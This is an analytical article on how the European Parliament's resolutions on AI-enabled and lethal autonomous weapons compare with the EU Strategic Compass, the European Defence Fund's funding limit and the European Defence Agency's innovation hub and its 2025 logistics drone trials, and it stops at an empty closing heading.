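# The European Parliament on Emerging Defence Technologies in the EU Strategic Compass

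## The Strategic Compass and the Parliament's powers over defence

The Strategic Compass is the European Union's action plan for security and defence. Ministers from the 27 member states approved it in the Council of the EU on 21 March 2022, and national leaders endorsed it at a European Council meeting that ended on 25 March, a month after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The plan commits the governments to goals for 2030 in crisis response, protection against threats, military equipment and partnerships. Part of it concerns emerging and disruptive technologies (EDTs), new technologies that planners expect to change warfare, such as artificial intelligence (AI), quantum computing and autonomous systems.

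The European Parliament, the EU's directly elected chamber, had no vote on the Strategic Compass, but it has passed resolutions on it, both before and after its adoption. These resolutions call for more military technology made in Europe and for limits on how armed forces use it, two aims that can conflict. Their influence depends on what the governments wrote in the Compass and on the few areas of EU defence policy that require Parliament's consent.

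### How the governments wrote it

Work on the Strategic Compass began on 17 June 2020, when EU defence ministers asked Josep Borrell for an analysis of the threats facing the Union, as background for the document, which the Council adopted in 2022. Borrell was then the EU's High Representative, who runs its common foreign policy, and head of the European Defence Agency (EDA), which supports joint military research and equipment projects. The EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS), drafted the Compass, and the EDA supplied material for the chapter on investment, according to the agency's magazine, *European Defence Matters* (2022).

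*The EU's Strategic Compass* (Knezović and Duić, 2023) divides the process into three phases: a joint threat analysis, discussions among member states from early 2021, and a final phase of corrections that ended in March 2022. Borrell took a 28-page draft to the European Commission on 10 November 2021. Agence Europe's *Towards Single Defence?* notes that all five of its sections made it into the final version, so the structure predates the full-scale war. However, the drafters rewrote the text between the invasion on 24 February and the Council's approval 25 days later.

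After an opening survey of threats, the final text has four parts:

- Act covers missions and crises, and includes a force of up to 5,000 troops that the EU can deploy quickly.
- Secure deals with intelligence, cyberattacks, disinformation, space and the sea, and also with arms control.
- Invest is about defence spending, innovation and capability development, which means planning, funding and producing the equipment that armed forces need.
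- Partner concerns NATO, the United Nations and friendly states.

The EEAS's *Progress on the Implementation of the Strategic Compass* (2024) counts more than 80 actions in the Compass. Many have deadlines, but the actions are political promises rather than law. Borrell wrote in the EDA's magazine that results depend on the member states, because "they hold the competences, the prerogatives and the assets".

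By June 2026 Borrell's successor, Kaja Kallas, could report that many of the Compass's original objectives had been met. The EEAS's *Annual Progress Report on the Implementation of the Strategic Compass* (2026) also concedes that the strategic environment had deteriorated faster than the EU had responded. The Compass was still in use at that point, but the report refers to an upcoming European Security Strategy.

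### What Parliament can and cannot do

Under Article 42(4) of the Treaty on European Union, the Council decides unanimously on the common security and defence policy (CSDP), the part of EU foreign policy that covers military and civilian missions and defence cooperation. Proposals come from the High Representative or a member state. Knezović and Duić point out that the unanimity requirement sets the CSDP apart from the rest of foreign policy, where the Council takes some decisions by qualified majority. Article 36 of the treaty obliges the High Representative to consult Parliament regularly on the main choices and lets Parliament ask questions and make recommendations, but gives it no power to decide.

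Parliament mostly uses that right through own-initiative resolutions. The main regular example is the annual CSDP resolution, in which Parliament assesses the past year's policy. These resolutions state Parliament's position but are not legally binding. They can still matter indirectly, because that position may guide Parliament's negotiators when a binding law comes up.

The Strategic Compass does not mention Parliament or give it any role. Its conclusion calls on the High Representative to report to the European Council on progress every year, in consultation with the Commission and the EDA.

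Parliament does not run the EDA either. Defence ministers steer the agency through its Steering Board, where they approved its Hub for EU Defence Innovation (HEDI) on 17 May 2022.

Parliament has more influence where money comes from the EU budget. The clearest case is the European Defence Fund (EDF), which pays for joint defence research and development. The European Parliament's *Report on the implementation of the common security and defence policy*, its annual report for 2024, cites the fund's 2021 regulation as a joint act of Parliament and the Council. Parliament could therefore negotiate the conditions for funding, including those on lethal autonomous weapons, and any terms it secured became law.

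The same applies to some later measures on themes from the Compass. In December 2025 Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on stricter screening of foreign investments. In 2026 the institutions were negotiating AGILE, a pilot programme to speed up the delivery of new defence technologies, and the EEAS expected them to finish by the end of the year.

Parliament's influence through the European Defence Fund is real but small. According to the European External Action Service, the fund has allocated a little over €6 billion across six annual work programmes, or roughly €1 billion a year. By comparison, total defence research and development spending in the EU was projected to reach about €17 billion in 2025. The largest new EU defence instrument, Security Action for Europe, offers member states up to €150 billion in loans. The Council adopted it under Article 122 of the Treaty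 on the Functioning of the European Union, an emergency clause that gives Parliament no vote.

### From subcommittee to full committee

Parliament follows these matters through SEDE, its body for security and defence. SEDE began in 2004 as a subcommittee (IEU Monitoring, 2025). It worked under the Foreign Affairs Committee and was still a subcommittee when the governments adopted the Compass.

After the 2024 elections, the Liberals and the centre-right European People's Party pressed for the subcommittee on security and defence (SEDE) to become a full committee. Soler (2024), in *European Parliament subcommittee on security and defence unlikely to be promoted*, cited several sources who expected SEDE to remain a subcommittee. But within six months, on 18 December 2024, Parliament voted 448 to 161, with 40 abstentions, to create full committees for both defence and public health (Agence Europe,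 *European Parliament sets up standing committees on Security and Defence*).

The decision, the European Parliament's *Amendment of Annex VI* (2024), gives the new committee 43 members and a long list of responsibilities. These include the "regular review of strategic defence decisions and policies" (point 3), defence research and innovation (point 6), oversight of the EDA (point 9), and arms control and disarmament (points 11 and 14). The same members therefore now deal with both building and restraining military technology, although the list has no entry for AI or autonomous weapons.

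The change altered the division of labour within Parliament but not its treaty powers towards the Council, and its oversight of the EDA does not include the power to direct it. That division was still in dispute when the defence committee first met in January 2025 and elected the German liberal Marie-Agnes Strack-Zimmermann as chair. Table.Media's *EU Parliament* (2025) reported that the industry and foreign affairs committees did not want to give up the European Defence Industry Programme, then the most important piece of EU defence legislation. The dispute mattered because Parliament's votes are binding only on legislation.

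### What the Compass contains on technology

The governments' own wording is in the Council of the European Union's *A Strategic Compass for Security and Defence* (2022), Council document 7371/22. Most of the technology material sits in the Invest chapter, on pages 30 to 38. The passages that matter most are these:

| Subject | Wording | Page |
|---|---|---|
| EDTs | "re-shaping military affairs and defence markets" | 34 |
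| EDTs | "key to maintaining a military advantage" | 35 |
| AI, quantum computing and big data in cyber defence | "to achieve comparative advantages" | 32 |
| Naval systems | "unmanned platforms for surface and underwater control" | 32 |
| Technological sovereignty | "in some critical technology areas, mitigating strategic dependencies in others" | 30 |
| Innovation hub | "In 2022, we will establish a Defence Innovation Hub" | 38 |
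| Ethics and law | "promote the relevant ethical and legal standards" | 35 |
| UN weapons talks | "defining and applying common norms" | 35 |

The Strategic Compass mentions AI four times in its 47 pages. AI comes first in the list of EDTs on page 34, and on page 32 the EU promises "intensive use" of it in cyber operations. Page 20 includes it among several means of moving troops and equipment around Europe faster. Page 35 lists it with semiconductors, cloud services and quantum computing as a technology for which Europe may depend too heavily on others. These passages thus deal with acquiring AI or securing its supply, and none addresses which decisions armed forces may leave to it.

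The Compass never describes a weapon as "autonomous". It uses the word only for EU decision-making, access to space, satellite intelligence and African-led peace operations. It does have many references to drones, including unmanned air and maritime systems already under development (page 31), remotely piloted aircraft that are to join existing combat fleets (page 32), unmanned naval platforms (page 37) and defences against drones. But "unmanned" and "remotely piloted" describe where the crew is, not how much the machine decides for itself. It is hard to tell from the text whether the drafters avoided calling weapons autonomous on purpose.

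The Compass does not define EDTs either. It only lists them on page 34, where it also includes advanced propulsion, bio- and nanotechnology and new materials. Other lists from the period differ. The Carnegie Endowment (2021), for example, included drones, secure networks and space technologies. In *Promoting Technological Sovereignty and Innovation*, a report on a workshop held while the Compass was being prepared, Mölling and Schimmel (2021) argued that EDTs cut across all four parts of the Compass. The final text mentions EDTs in other chapters, for instance as a subject for cooperation with NATO, but the commitments to develop them are in the Invest chapter, which probably helps explain why the document treats them mainly as a matter of spending and supply.

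Technological sovereignty means the EU's ability to develop, produce and use critical technologies without depending on outside suppliers. The Compass uses the term twice, on pages 30 and 35, but does not define it. The legal scholar Mola (2023) sets out a three-part framework, then traces the idea through the text.

Governments want sovereignty only in "some" areas. In the rest, they are content to reduce the risks of dependence, and they want to keep cooperating with like-minded partners. They do not specify which technologies belong in which group, but they do provide for a Commission observatory to identify dependencies, screening of foreign investments in defence firms, and a review in 2023 of risks to the supply chains of critical infrastructure, above all digital infrastructure (page 38).

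The EDA's largest task was to host the innovation hub, in partnership with the Commission, and to define the hub's parameters within its own framework, which in practice left them to defence ministers. The agency was also to help the Commission analyse gaps in defence investment by mid-May 2022 (page 36) and design an innovation scheme (page 34). Its existing action plan on EDTs was to feed into the work on dependencies (page 35). None of its tasks concerns the legal or ethical side of the technologies, which fits what the agency had lobbied for. Its chief executive, Jiří Šedivý, told the agency's magazine that it had continuously insisted on "full spectrum, high-end capabilities" as the end result.

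The Compass contains little language on responsible use, meaning wording that ties military technology to human control, law, ethics or a ban. The most relevant passage is two sentences on page 35, in which the governments promise to work with partners on ethical and legal standards and call cooperation at the UN essential, especially in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This treaty restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Since 2017 a group of government experts has also met under it to discuss lethal autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack human targets without meaningful human control. Readers who know this may take the mention of the Convention as a reference to autonomous weapons, but the Compass itself does not make the connection.

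The Strategic Compass contains nothing on human control over weapons, does not mention lethal autonomous weapon systems, and proposes no limit on any military use of AI. It does commit the EU to international humanitarian law in all conflict situations (p. 16) and to preserving arms control in the face of new technologies (p. 25). It also supports UN norms of "responsible behaviour", but only in outer space (p. 24).

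The general pledge to respect humanitarian law leaves open how that law applies to a machine that picks its own targets, which is much of what states have been arguing about at the UN. One can still defend the omission, because humanitarian law binds armed forces whatever weapon they use, so the pledge already covers autonomous weapons. Under unanimity, any single government could also have blocked firmer wording.

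The governments also made the pledge on ethical and legal standards hard to check, because they gave it no date and put no body in charge of it. The pledge appears neither in the list of objectives on page 38, which sets a deadline for the innovation hub, nor among the arms-control objectives on page 29.

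## What Parliament asked for before the Compass was adopted, 2018 to March 2022

The governments' undated pledge on ethical and legal standards was far less than Parliament had been asking for since 2018. Before the Compass was finished, members had twice called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and had put a limit on them into EU law. They repeated the call a month before the governments adopted the Compass, in a resolution that otherwise pressed mainly for more European military capability.

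### The 2018 resolution on autonomous weapons

On 12 September 2018 Parliament adopted its *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (2018) by 566 votes to 47, with 73 abstentions. Six of its eight political groups had tabled the text. Members asked for a common EU position that ensures "meaningful human control over the critical functions of weapon systems", and they wanted it before the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met that November. The longer quotation in Conn's *European Parliament Passes Resolution Supporting a Ban on Killer Robots* (2018) includes the words "including during deployment", so a check at the design stage alone would not have been enough. Members also called for talks on a legally binding ban, and campaigners took up this demand in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Heed the European Parliament's Call*.

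A weapon counts as a lethal autonomous weapon if humans lack meaningful control over its critical functions, which are selecting and attacking individual targets. The definition does not explain "meaningful". The European Student Think Tank's *Towards Comprehensive Regulation* (2025) notes that Parliament treated automated, remotely operated and teleoperated systems as non-autonomous. Much therefore depends on where an automated weapon becomes an autonomous one, which the definition does not settle. Members added that EU forces did not operate any lethal autonomous weapons at the time, so the resolution did not call for armies to give up anything they already had.

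The resolution was not binding, and the EU's diplomats wanted something milder. Federica Mogherini, then High Representative, had addressed Parliament the day before the vote. The EEAS's *Autonomous weapons must remain under human control, Mogherini says at European Parliament* presents the resolution as reflecting her position. Parliament and Mogherini agreed that humans must decide on the use of lethal force and that the Convention was the right forum. But the EEAS described the Convention as a place to regulate these weapons, while Parliament wanted to prohibit them. The EEAS also warned against measures that would hamper civilian research on AI.

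### The 2021 resolution on artificial intelligence

Parliament returned to the subject on 20 January 2021 in a much broader text on AI and international law, which passed by 364 votes to 274, with 52 abstentions. Large parts of it concern courts, health care, facial recognition and transport, so the smaller majority is poor evidence that support for a weapons ban had fallen.

This time members said more about what control involves. In the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence*, they asked that a human always be able to correct, halt or disable a military AI system if it behaves unexpectedly or someone attacks or interferes with it. They also wanted the person responsible for each decision to be identifiable. Janes' *No human out of the loop for autonomous weapons* and a later Janes report on the plenary vote show that members also wanted a human always to take the decision to select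 a target and use lethal force. This is a stronger safeguard than an off switch, since a weapon with an off switch could still pick its own targets.

The resolution is less clear about exceptions. Members repeated their call for a ban on "killer robots", but they also wrote that lethal autonomous weapons should be a last resort and are lawful only under strict human control. That makes little sense under the 2018 definition, because a weapon under strict human control would not count as a lethal autonomous weapon. The most likely explanation is that the 2021 text uses the term for a wider class of weapons and would ban only those that can attack without meaningful control. This fits the committee stage, where members sought an international ban on "human-out-of-the-loop" weapons, which leave people out of the decision.

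Like the 2018 resolution, this one had no legal force. Members were still asking for the common position they had wanted by November 2018.

### The limit in the European Defence Fund

Parliament got further with the European Defence Fund, because it shared the power to write the fund's rules. In the 2018 resolution, members had already said they would press for limits on autonomous weapons in the fund. *The European Defence Fund* (Turek, 2024) traces what happened next. Turek, a lawyer at the Parliament, wrote it in a personal capacity for Article 36, an organisation that works to reduce harm from weapons.

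The Commission's proposal mentioned autonomy only in a recital, an introductory passage that explains a law. Parliament moved the issue into the binding articles, and the wording then changed again before the final text:

| Version | Missing control | Targets | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal | "any human control" over engagement | Any lethal strike | None stated, but eligibility would follow international law |
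| Parliament's first amendment | "meaningful human control" over critical functions | Individual targets | None in the quoted wording |
| Final regulation | "the possibility for meaningful human control" | Strikes against humans | Early warning systems and defensive countermeasures |

The final wording, in Article 10(6) of *Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (2021), is narrower than Parliament's. If an operator can either supervise a drone or leave it to attack on its own, its eligibility for funding under Parliament's amendment depends on whether a person actually controls the choice of target. Under the regulation, the option of supervising the drone might be enough to keep it eligible. The funding ban also doesn't cover a weapon that targets only radars, and it is unclear how the Commission should treat one that targets vehicles with people inside. Article 2 of the regulation defines 24 terms,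 but not "meaningful human control".

The limit is binding, but it applies only to what the fund pays for, so member states remain free to develop the same weapons with their own money. Two later amendments to the regulation left the limit unchanged.

Applicants must also go through an ethics procedure under Article 7. They assess their own project, and the Commission then screens the proposal with independent experts. It orders a fuller assessment if there are serious concerns and rejects proposals it finds ethically unacceptable. In its guidelines, the Commission asks which functions of a weapon will be automated or autonomous, and how people will keep meaningful control over the most important decisions. The procedure therefore relies heavily on what applicants disclose. Three years after the regulation's adoption, Turek was still recommending that officials explain in international talks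 how they apply the control test in practice.

Turek argues that lawmakers would not have needed a separate rule on autonomous weapons if they had thought existing international law was sufficient. She also points out that all 27 governments voted for the regulation, although some had opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" in international talks. Their votes are good evidence that they could accept the phrase in EU law, but weaker evidence that they would accept it in a treaty, because a condition on EU grants restricts a government much less than a limit on its own arsenal.

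Parliament agreed to promote new military technology in the same regulation that restricts one use of it. The regulation reserves between 4 and 8 percent of the fund for disruptive defence technologies and rewards proposals for their disruptive potential.

### The resolution of February 2022

Parliament's last major statement before the Compass was its annual CSDP resolution of 17 February 2022, adopted a week before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine by 369 votes to 197, with 123 abstentions. Borrell opened the debate two days earlier by saying it was taking place "because the Treaty wants it to take place" (IEU Monitoring, 2022). The rapporteur, the French liberal Nathalie Loiseau, welcomed the Compass as "ambitious yet pragmatic" and said the problem was more a lack of political will than a lack of means (EU Reporter, 2022).

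The Foreign Affairs Committee had approved her report in December 2021, and Parliament published that version on 21 December. In it, members cite the 2018 resolution and write that AI, space capabilities and quantum computing bring opportunities and challenges. In paragraph 2 they call for stronger "digital and technological sovereignty", which they link to the dependencies that the COVID-19 pandemic exposed.

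The second half of the report contains most of the detail on technology. Paragraphs 57 to 68 deal with capability and industry, and the requests there are specific:

- a larger budget for the European Defence Fund after 2027, following cuts to the original plan
- less paperwork and more investment for small firms, and joint field tests of equipment developed with EU money
- support for European "industrial champions", with technology roadmaps to make long projects more predictable
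- an exemption from value added tax for defence equipment designed and developed in the EU
- care that NATO's new innovation fund for EDTs, which 16 EU members had joined, does not duplicate EU work

In these twelve paragraphs, members welcome the European Defence Fund's "clear rules" but never mention human control. They mention only one restraint on weapons, the EU's common position on arms exports. They may have seen no need to repeat what the regulation already said, and a separate part of the report deals with autonomous weapons.

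In paragraph 69, members want emerging technologies used throughout the Union, "keeping in mind the need to control their use", and ask for an analysis of how AI affects defence, including malicious uses. In paragraph 70, they ask the EU to lead efforts towards a global framework for AI-enabled weapons. They also ask for a joint position that ensures meaningful human control and for negotiations on a binding ban on "fully autonomous weapons", and they support the talks under the Convention.

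The phrase "fully autonomous weapons" is new compared with 2018, and the report does not define it. It could mean the same weapons as before, or only those that need no human at any stage, which would make the ban narrower. It is hard to say that Parliament deliberately lowered its demand, because paragraph 70 also keeps the older standard of control over critical functions.

The plenary changed the report mainly in response to events. The European Parliament's official summary of the adopted text, *Implementation of the common security and defence policy*, records that members condemned Russia's deployment on Ukraine's territory and borders. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *The EU must speak with one voice on foreign policy* reports that they also called for more military assistance to Ukraine. The committee had already asked the EU to consider agreements with Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine on increased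 security and military assistance.

The committee had also wanted every member state to spend at least 2 percent of its economic output on defence, but the plenary applied the target only to those in NATO. The plenary largely kept the technology demands. The summaries of both versions include the same requests on AI-enabled weapons and on sovereignty, and the adopted text's call for a binding ban, as quoted by Turek, is identical to the committee's. The opening of the capability chapter, as published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2022), also closely matches the committee's version.

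### Who opposed the resolution, and why

The vote in the Foreign Affairs Committee on 10 December 2021 gives a good idea of where the resistance lay, though some members may have voted differently in plenary after the amendments:

| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 17 | 0 | 1 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Renew (liberal) | 9 | 0 | 0 |
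| European Conservatives and Reformists | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Identity and Democracy (far right) | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| The Left | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Members outside any group | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The Left gave the fullest reasons, in a minority report by Özlem Demirel, Clare Daly and Mick Wallace. They objected to particular military technology, including the planned Future Combat Air System and offensive cyber capabilities, and to EU money going to arms companies. They also objected to integration, seeing a military headquarters as a step towards an EU army and arguing that the treaty's mutual defence clause turns the Union into a military alliance. They wanted a foreign policy without a military side. The minority report does not mention AI or autonomous weapons.

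Demirel also proposed an amendment on democratic control, recorded in *Activities of Özlem DEMIREL related to 2021/2183(INI)* on Parltrack, a database on Parliament's work. In it, she criticised the fact that neither national nor European parliamentarians could see the threat analysis behind the Compass. The committee did not adopt that criticism, but it did ask for parliamentary consultation on future threat assessments.

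The recorded objections from the right concern integration. Parltrack's *46 Amendments of Assita KANKO related to 2021/2183(INI)* shows that Kanko, a Conservative, wanted to replace a reference to a "European Defence Union" with one to stronger national forces and coordination with NATO. The committee's text still mentioned the union, but she voted for the report.

The Greens' position is less clear. They had co-sponsored the 2018 resolution, yet all six of their committee members voted against this report, without attaching a minority report to explain why. A month earlier, three other Greens had backed an opinion from the Constitutional Affairs Committee that favoured a stronger EU defence and fewer national vetoes. This suggests that the Greens did not object to integration itself, but three votes on another text are weak evidence. The final vote also covered the whole report, including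 missions in Africa and relations with Turkey, so it does not show how many members supported or opposed the paragraph on autonomous weapons.

### Parliament's demands and the final Compass

The governments approved the Compass 32 days after Parliament's vote. The table compares its wording with the main technology demands in Loiseau's report:

| Parliament's demand | What the Compass contains | Result |
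|---|---|---|
| Secure supply chains for defence technology | An observatory for dependencies, investment screening and a supply-chain review | Mostly met, as promises |
| Digital and technological sovereignty | Sovereignty in "some" critical areas and reduced risk in others | Weakened |
| EU leadership on rules for AI-enabled weapons | An undated pledge to promote ethical and legal standards | Weakened |
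| Support for UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons | Support for the Convention, without naming the weapons | Weakened |
| An analysis of AI's effects on defence, including malicious use | No such analysis | Absent |
| A joint position on meaningful human control | No mention of human control | Absent |
| Negotiations on a binding ban | No mention of a ban | Absent |

The two institutions were closer on sovereignty than their wording suggests, since neither proposed that Europe make everything itself. Parliament did not qualify its demand with "some", but it asked the EU only to re-evaluate its dependence on actors that do not share its values, and it wanted close cooperation with the United States and NATO.

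Parliament may have had little influence on the points where the two documents agree. Borrell's draft of the Compass was already a month old when the committee voted, and several of Parliament's requests endorse plans that others had already announced, such as Borrell's rapid deployment force and the Commission's law on semiconductors. Parliament may therefore have taken these ideas from the executive, or both may have taken them from the same debate. The successive drafts show, however, that Parliament added the funding limit on autonomous weapons.

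The need for unanimity only partly explains why the Compass has no common position on human control, because every government had accepted "meaningful human control" in the European Defence Fund eleven months earlier. A government could still have refused to apply the phrase to its own forces as well as to EU grants, or perhaps nobody proposed it during the drafting.

By contrast, the governments promised an innovation hub that Loiseau's committee had not requested in its report. The committee did support incubation and investment for small defence firms.

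## The defence innovation hub in the European Defence Agency, 2021 to 2026

The governments, rather than Parliament, initiated the innovation hub. On 10 May 2021, ten months before adopting the Compass, ministers called for the EDA to play a stronger role in "fostering defence innovation including disruptive technologies". In paragraph 18 of the Council of the EU's *Council Conclusions on Security and Defence* (2021), they invited Borrell to present options by the end of the year. One of his options was a hub inside the agency, which a draft summary of the Compass published by EUobserver also includes.

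Defence ministers approved the hub, HEDI, on 17 May 2022, less than two months after the Council approved the Compass. The agency launched it at its first European Defence Innovation Day, almost certainly on 31 May. The programme in the European Defence Agency's *European Defence Innovation Day* (2022) gives that date, as does a later agency paper on the hub. Cyprus's defence ministry, which had a stand at the event, also gave that date, according to Defence ReDefined's *Ministry of Defence participation in the 1st European Defence Innovation Day* (2022). But Al Defaiya's *First European Defence Innovation Day Calls for More Investment & Cooperation* (2022), a press report from 2 June, puts the event on 1 June.

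### How the hub works

HEDI is not a separate body. It sits inside the EDA and relies on the agency's own staff, and ministers added that it should not come at the expense of existing work. The European Defence Agency's *Hub for EU Defence Innovation Established within EDA* (2022) sets out three steps:

1. Build networks and share good practice, mostly with resources the agency already had.
2. Offer practical services, such as more prizes in more fields, money to test new ideas and help in turning them into equipment.
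3. Become an EU-wide platform for joint design and experiments, with activities that member states would choose later.

Governments also control what the hub works on, because it has to follow the priorities they have agreed for military capabilities, research and industry. This makes it more likely that someone will want the results, but it may leave less room for technologies that no ministry has asked for yet.

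The European Defence Agency's *Hub for EU Defence Innovation (HEDI)*, the founding factsheet, divides the work into six groups of activities. The examples below come from the European Defence Agency's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) and from the European Defence Agency's *HEDI 2.0*, a booklet of December 2025:

| Activity | Plan in 2022 | Later example |
|---|---|---|
| Common picture | Expert networks that compare methods and follow EDTs | A network of national innovation experts |
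| Innovation prizes | Seed money for ideas at any stage of development | Two prizes of €30,000 in 2024 |
| Innovation challenges | Short contests and hackathons that end in a basic working product | A contest to build ground robots in Kraków, May 2025 |
| Proofs of concept and demonstrators | Contracts to develop the most promising technologies | AI for war games on air and missile defence, 2024 |
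| Innovation shows | Yearly exhibitions and conferences | Nearly 1,000 participants in Kraków, May 2025 |
| Uptake of innovation | Multinational trials that prepare equipment for use | Trials of drones and ground robots in Italy, 2025 |

The agency first awarded its innovation prize in 2018, before HEDI existed. HEDI was meant to increase the number of prizes and the fields they covered. The 2024 winners were a Greek firm that builds digital models of ports and pipelines, and a French firm whose system locates soldiers underground or inside buildings.

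The hub's cost is hard to determine because the agency's annual report lists HEDI among the studies funded from its operational budget, without a separate total. The hub can also draw on projects that groups of member states fund separately. The EDA's entire general budget was €51.9 million in 2024, and it had 195 staff at the end of that year. By comparison, the European Defence Fund had supported 224 projects with around €4 billion by December 2025, according to the European Commission (2025).

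### The Commission's scheme and NATO's accelerator

The Commission runs its own EU Defence Innovation Scheme (EUDIS), mostly through the European Defence Fund. EUDIS largely helps companies. The European Commission's *Follow up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026) describes research calls reserved for small firms, a platform that introduces firms to investors, and an equity facility that invests in venture capital funds. EUDIS also has a business accelerator and holds hackathons.

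HEDI starts from a military problem. The agency contrasts its support for innovators with business development programmes, and says it is interested only in solving specific military challenges. In principle, a drone company could go to EUDIS to find investors and to HEDI to find out whether soldiers can use its drone.

The two schemes overlap in practice, since both fund small firms and have used hackathons. The Commission also has the EDA manage some of its projects, including some from EUDIS. The European Defence Agency's *EU Commission, EDA sign financial agreement; more EDF projects for EDA* (2025) describes a June 2025 deal that would raise the number of such projects from 24 to more than 40, worth around €300 million in total. This money is separate from HEDI's budget, but it probably gives the agency more influence over defence innovation than the hub's own activities do.

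Ministers also told HEDI to keep its work consistent with NATO's, especially that of the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA). Parliament had voiced a similar worry about duplication in February 2022. The agency says in its 2025 booklet that it coordinates closely with DIANA, but the booklet gives no example of a joint project.

### The 2025 field trials

The best-documented HEDI activity is its first operational experimentation campaign, OPEX 2025, which tested autonomous systems for military logistics. The tasks were carrying supplies over the last stretch to troops and evacuating the wounded. The agency invited bids in July 2024 and awarded seven contracts that December. Six went to companies that supplied vehicles, in categories that a European Defence Agency factsheet defines by type and load:

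| Category | Company | Load per vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Low-cost, expendable drones | Beyond Vision (Portugal) | Under 10 kg |
| Vertical take-off drones | Altus LSA (Greece) | Up to 50 kg |
| Heavy-lift drones | Schiebel (Austria) | Over 50 kg |
| Low-cost, expendable ground robots | Alisys (Spain) | Under 100 kg |
| Medium wheeled ground robots | PIAP (Poland) | 100 to 1,000 kg |
| Medium tracked ground robots | ARX Robotics (Germany) | 100 to 1,000 kg |

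The seventh contract went to a French-led team under Extensee, which helped design the experiment, collect the data and assess what armed forces would have to change to use the systems. A working group of 76 specialists from 14 member states, Switzerland and Ukraine supported the campaign. Defence Industry Europe's *EDA tests autonomous systems in preparation for 2025 Operational Experimentation (OPEX) campaign* reports that agency experts visited the companies before the campaign to check that each system met technical, reliability, operational and safety standards.

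The Italian Army hosted the trials at its test centre in Montelibretti, near Rome, and the agency chose a second site at Nettuno for more difficult scenarios. Over five weeks, the teams tested the machines one by one and then combined drones and ground robots in simulated missions. The European Defence Agency's *First EU-level OPEX campaign tests UAV and UGV systems in Italy* (2025) covers the demonstration for senior visitors on 3 July.

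The European Defence Agency published the campaign's results in *Autonomous Systems for Cross-Domain Logistics* in December 2025. The campaign involved 18 vehicles, 150 participants in the field and 17 countries. It included 333 missions over 280 hours of testing and cost €1.2 million.

These figures measure activity rather than performance. The briefing omits the share of missions that succeeded, any comparison of the six companies' systems and how often an operator had to step in. Without the number of operator interventions, it is difficult to know how autonomous the systems were. The agency may well have shared more with governments, since Extensee's contract required it to analyse the data and companies have commercial reasons to keep test results private.

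HEDI has also worked directly on AI. In 2024 it awarded what the annual report calls a major contract to bring AI into war games on air and missile defence. A demonstration for military users was planned for early 2025. The report does not give the contractor's name or the price.

### Why the agency created HEDI 2.0

By 2025, after two years of running the hub, the agency had concluded that under its original approach "promising early ideas were not sufficiently connected to real operational use". This is a fairly serious admission, because the hub existed in large part to make that connection.

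The agency's answer was HEDI 2.0, the third step in the 2022 plan, which regroups the six activities into four services:

- Defence Frontier Insights looks for useful technologies in civilian and military research, partly through patents, and judges their military value.
- The Innovators Forge sets a military problem, pays innovators to work on it in stages and drops the weaker solutions after each stage.
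- Uptake of Innovation runs field trials such as OPEX and is meant to produce a plan for wider adoption after each one.
- Strengthening Connections covers events, a training course planned for 2026 and the network of national experts, which now meets three or four times a year.

Most of this has a counterpart in the 2022 factsheet, which already included trials, contests and expert networks. The bigger change is in the order of the work, since an idea under HEDI 2.0 should start from a need that armed forces have identified, pass through several rounds of selection and then be tested by military users in the field. The agency also wants more flexible procurement methods so that successful trials can lead to purchases. It plans to raise the hub's budget gradually but has not said by how much.

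### Has it put technology into use?

There is good evidence that HEDI can organise a multinational trial, but little evidence that it has delivered technology to soldiers. The agency's published results from OPEX 2025 do not include any purchases. When Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen visited in March 2026, the agency presented the previous summer's trials as an example of its innovation work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU military innovation ramps up with unmanned tech trials* (2026). The Commission also cited the trials in its 2026 reply to Parliament, along with a new HEDI initiative on drones.

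The trials may have succeeded despite the lack of purchases, since HEDI cannot make governments buy anything and defence ministries often take years to choose equipment. But speed is the hub's main selling point. At the July demonstration, the agency's chief executive, André Denk, said the war in Ukraine was "compressing years of development into weeks". OPEX took about a year from the call for bids to the final demonstration, and it came three years after ministers approved the hub.

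Scale is another weakness. In its 2024 report, the agency said Europe's approach to defence innovation was still too fragmented and its investment far below that of the United States and China. A hub with borrowed staff and trials costing €1.2 million can't do much about that by itself. Kallas, who also heads the EDA, wrote in its *The new defence imperative* (2025) that the agency "should be the defence innovation hub everyone in the defence sector turns to", which suggests she did not think it was one yet.

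The European Defence Agency (EDA) says on the hub's current web page, *Advancing defence innovation from idea to capability*, that HEDI works with EUDIS and NATO to create synergies and avoid duplication. It does not explain who decides when two schemes want to support the same kind of project. That question is becoming more pressing as the EU adds programmes. The Commission proposed AGILE in March 2026, and it is working with the EDA and Ukraine on counter-drone technology through BraveTechEU.

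### Responsible use in the hub's documents

The hub's public documents contain no language on responsible use. The 2022 launch announcement and factsheet, the HEDI 2.0 documents and the current web page do not mention human control, humanitarian law or ethics. The factsheet refers to the "fast weaponisation" of new technologies, but as a reason for Europe to keep up. In the 2025 booklet, the agency promises "stronger European technological sovereignty", so the hub's aims do include one of Parliament's two main demands on technology.

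The EDA has addressed the subject elsewhere. Seventy experts worked on its white paper on trustworthy AI in defence, which was published at the end of 2024 and is supposed to shape the agency's next AI action plan. The agency also lists legal and humanitarian challenges among the topics for its work on loitering munitions, drones that circle an area before striking a target. But the HEDI documents do not refer to the white paper or make its findings a condition for support.

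Trials that HEDI funds from the agency's own budget fall outside the European Defence Fund's limit on autonomous weapons. This gap mattered little in OPEX 2025, where the machines carried supplies and not weapons, but it could matter more if HEDI moves on to armed drones.

### What Parliament has said and what it can check

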